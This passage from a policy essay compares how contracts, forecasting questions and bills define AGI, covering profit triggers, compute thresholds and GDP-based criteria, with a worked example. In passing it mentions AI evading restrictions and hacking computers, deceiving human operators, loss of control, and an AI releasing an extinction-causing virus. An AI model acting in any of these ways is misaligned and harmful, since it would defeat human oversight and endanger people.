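The ratings are less reliable than the audit. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and gave the ratings, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would rate the definitions the same way. Two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a definition deserves "partial" or "low", but they are less likely to disagree about who wrote it or who gets paid when a system meets it. Checking those facts would have immediately exposed the weakness of the 2019 arrangement, since OpenAI had written the definition, stood to gain from a declaration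 and had the first say on whether to make one.

Copying somebody else's definition is also risky, because they can change it. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their clause when it no longer suited them. A country that had adopted the same definition in its laws would have had no say in the change, and could have been left applying a rule that both companies had abandoned.

### How forecasters write the rules

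In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for essays that changed its views on AI. It had to define AGI, and did so by its effect on the world. AGI would count as developed once AI systems powered a transformation as profound as one would expect if cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour.

The fund added that human extinction, or a drastic reduction in humanity's future potential, would count automatically, because it might not show up as rapid GDP growth. Under a rule based only on growth, AGI would not have counted as having arrived if AI killed everyone before the economy had time to accelerate.

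The addition also created a false positive. A reader on an online forum asked about a person using a narrow AI system to design a virus that wiped out humanity. The reply was that this should not count. It probably would count if the AI formed the intention, developed the virus and released it without human direction, even if it could not yet match the economic output of full automation. The effect is the same in both cases, so the rule now depends on whether the AI was responsible and intended the result, which nobody can determine from mortality statistics.

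On a forecasting site that rewards accuracy, a clause that counts extinction as a "yes" would give forecasters a reason to understate their forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will transform the economy by some date, a 5% chance that it will cause extinction first, and a 75% chance of neither. The honest forecast is 25%. But the forecaster can collect a reward only if people survive, and the chance of transformation if they do is 20 in 95, or about 21%. A forecaster who cares only about the reward should therefore answer 21%. The Future Fund avoided this problem by judging essays on whether they changed its mind, so it didn't have to wait for the outcome.

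A long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus uses tests instead of effects. Forecasters predict when a single system will be able to pass a two-hour Turing test with determined interrogators, assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-style programming problems.

This is far more precise than the Future Fund's "profound transformation", but forecasters have to predict the date of those four results, whatever they think of AGI. The model car test requires a dexterous robot, so it could delay the answer for years after machines match people at most intellectual tasks. Somebody also has to run the tests. A question about economic growth avoids this problem because government statisticians already measure output.

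### Abilities, effects and computing power in legislation

Legislators have mostly defined advanced AI by what it can do. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, a 2025 Senate bill, S. 2604, defines AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The definition is loose, but the bill would only set up a committee to study what AGI could mean for national defence, so no financial or criminal penalty would depend on it.

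The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, needs much more care, because violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, expected it to struggle in a Republican-controlled Congress. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill's two definitions of superintelligence, both based on abilities. One covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the other covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

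A few words greatly change what the first definition covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary, includes systems whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to have such abilities. A system that equalled people at most tasks without beating them would be AGI as defined here. The summary's wording would ban such a system, but the wording Stan reports would not.

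The bill also lists six "precursor" characteristics, which it defines as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

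These are abilities too, but an effect could be evidence of them. If a laboratory's models began improving twice as fast and investigators traced this to AI, a prosecutor could use the acceleration to show that the AI could cause it. The prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that twice as fast is "greatly" faster, since the bill gives no number.

"Automate" is even harder to apply. Programs have automatically tried different training settings for years, so if automating any part of AI research is enough, the bill would ban some ordinary software. If a system has to automate the whole process, METR's assessment suggests that no model at Anthropic qualified in October 2026. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", and concludes that the bill would outlaw systems already in use at the leading laboratories.

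The sponsors might not consider this a mistake, since they also want to pause advanced AI development immediately. But people need to know beforehand whether they are committing a crime, and an engineer could reasonably ask for clearer wording than "could lead to". The penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

The bill uses a much clearer rule for the pause, which applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold measures an input rather than an ability or an effect. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would use about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the limit. Its developer could calculate this before starting. The rule's weakness is that computing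 power is only loosely related to ability. If better methods halved the computing power needed, a developer could use 9 × 10²⁴ operations to match a model that previously needed 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the pause would not apply.

#### When can a law wait for an effect?

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues that a ban should not depend on effects. Some proposals define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction, but if the rule applies only after extinction, nobody is left to enforce it. The essay recommends banning specific precursors, as nuclear treaties do, and holding developers liable for creating a risk even if they intended no harm and none has yet occurred.

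This argument is convincing for irreversible disasters, but governments often write observable effects into laws when they can repair the damage afterwards. In the United States, unemployed people can get extra weeks of benefits when their state's insured unemployment rate averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. Nobody has to prove why unemployment rose, so the same kind of trigger would help people equally whether the cause were AI or a recession.

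A government can also use effects to decide what to investigate. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises a 2025 Senate bill that would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. The bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes major harm to labour markets, deception of human operators and loss of control. The summary gives no figure for "major", but an official doesn't need one just to decide what to study.

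### What a usable criterion must specify

Each of these contracts, forecasts and bills ran into trouble over something its drafters had left open. Together they suggest seven matters to settle before anything depends on the verdict.

| Item | What to specify | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What people will measure | No set of accounts contains an "ability to generate" profit |
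| Threshold | How much is enough | A court has to decide whether twice as fast is "greatly" faster |
| Baseline | What to compare it with | The verdict changes with the year from which a basket of jobs is taken |
| Attribution rule | Whether AI must be the cause, and who has to show it | A person's use of a narrow tool counts as AGI |
| Time window | How long the change must last, and by what date | A company might take one year or 50 to earn $100 billion |
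| Judge | Who gives the verdict, and from which data | A company declares its own obligations over |
| Interests | Who gains from each verdict, and whether they can influence it | The side with more control over the figures wins |

Satya Nadella's benchmark of 10% world growth sets a threshold and loosely specifies the quantity to measure. Suppose several AI developers want to turn it into a binding promise to pay a fifth of their profits into a public fund if AI causes an economic boom.

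The developers first have to decide how to add up the world's output. Developing countries produce about 40% of it at market exchange rates, but about 60% if statisticians adjust for the lower prices in those countries. If developing countries grew by 16% and rich countries by 4%, world growth would be 8.8% by the first method and 11.2% by the second. The developers choose market exchange rates and adjust for inflation.

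The choice of baseline matters because economies rebound. If a pandemic cut world output by 10% in one year and output returned to its earlier path of 3% growth the next, growth in that second year would be about 18%. The developers should therefore compare output with its previous peak, so that recovery from a slump is not enough, and they should require the change to last. Three years of 10% growth raise output by 33.1% (1.1³ = 1.331), so the criterion should require output to be at least 33.1% above the highest level it had reached three or more years earlier.

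The parties to the contract can leave out a rule for attributing the growth to AI. World output has never grown this fast from a previous peak, so an ordinary boom is very unlikely to trigger the payments. With a threshold of 4%, they would have to prove that AI was responsible, because world growth came close to 4% or exceeded it in several years before the 2008 financial crisis. Economists could argue about that proof for years. A higher threshold makes attribution easier but misses smaller effects.

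The developers name the International Monetary Fund (IMF) as the judge because it already publishes estimates of world growth. They also have to name the edition, since statisticians revise their figures, as the American government did for the third quarter of 2026. They have to name a substitute source too, in case the IMF stops publishing the series.

The developers gain from a "no", but have little power to lower the output of the whole world. A government that hoped to receive money from the fund might exaggerate its own growth. If it produced 1% of world output and overstated its growth by ten percentage points, it would raise the world figure by only 0.1 points. The finished trigger could be:

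> Payments begin when the IMF's April figures first show that world output in the previous calendar year was at least 33.1% above its highest level in any year three or more years earlier. Output is adjusted for inflation and measured at market exchange rates.

This criterion is precise enough for a contract, but it is slow. If growth jumped to 10% at the beginning of 2030, output would pass the threshold in 2032 and the payments would begin in April 2033. The criterion would also miss AGI if bottlenecks held growth at 5%. These faults matter little in a promise to share the profits of a boom, because without a boom there is less to share, but they would be disastrous in a rule for deciding when to inspect a dangerous system.

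### When money depends on the measure

A measure can be a good sign until someone has a reason to change its value. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. People look for the easiest way to change the number, which often leaves the underlying situation as it was.

The profit threshold would have encouraged a perverse version of this, in which a company gets closer to "AGI" by cancelling the research meant to produce it. Suppose an AI company has $60 billion in annual revenue and spends $30 billion on running its models and $30 billion on research, so it makes no profit. If it cancelled all its research and kept its customers, it would earn $30 billion a year and reach $100 billion in total profit in a little over three years. A company that wanted to delay the verdict could spend all its surplus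 on research and report no profit, however capable its systems were.

Employment measures are just as easy to evade. If a government taxed companies for each worker they replaced with AI, a new company could start with ten employees and enough AI agents to do the work of a hundred. It would owe nothing, because it had not replaced any workers. Its older competitors would pay the tax or go out of business. If they went out of business, the tax records would contain no sign that AI had taken over their work.

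Drafters can choose vague or exact wording, but companies can exploit either. The lawyer's essay warns that companies will find ways around fuzzy definitions, particularly if the only penalty is a fine after the event. With an exact limit of 10²⁵ operations, a developer can stop at 9.9 × 10²⁴ and lose very little ability, or train a smaller model and give it more computing power each time somebody uses it. Regulators would at least know where to look, since five developers all stopping within 1% of the limit would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

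Regulators can change the limit to keep up with better training methods. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure of 10²⁵ operations to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and it allows the European Commission to amend that figure. But this makes the rules less predictable for developers and lets them lobby the Commission over the limit. Applying a new limit only to training runs that begin after its announcement would be fairer, because nobody would break a rule that did not exist when they started.

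Combining several measures makes evasion harder. A developer can easily keep one training run below a limit, but it is much harder to also hide the model's abilities from examiners, its electricity use from the power company and its effect on research from the staff. Inspectors should start collecting these figures before any penalty depends on them, so that they have earlier records to compare with later ones.

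A company can influence its own research data, including the figures behind Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research, much more than it can influence world output. The figures that change early enough to serve as a warning often come from the companies. A regulator who needs these figures should therefore send inspectors to collect the data directly, pay them from public funds, and bar them for some years from working at companies they have inspected.
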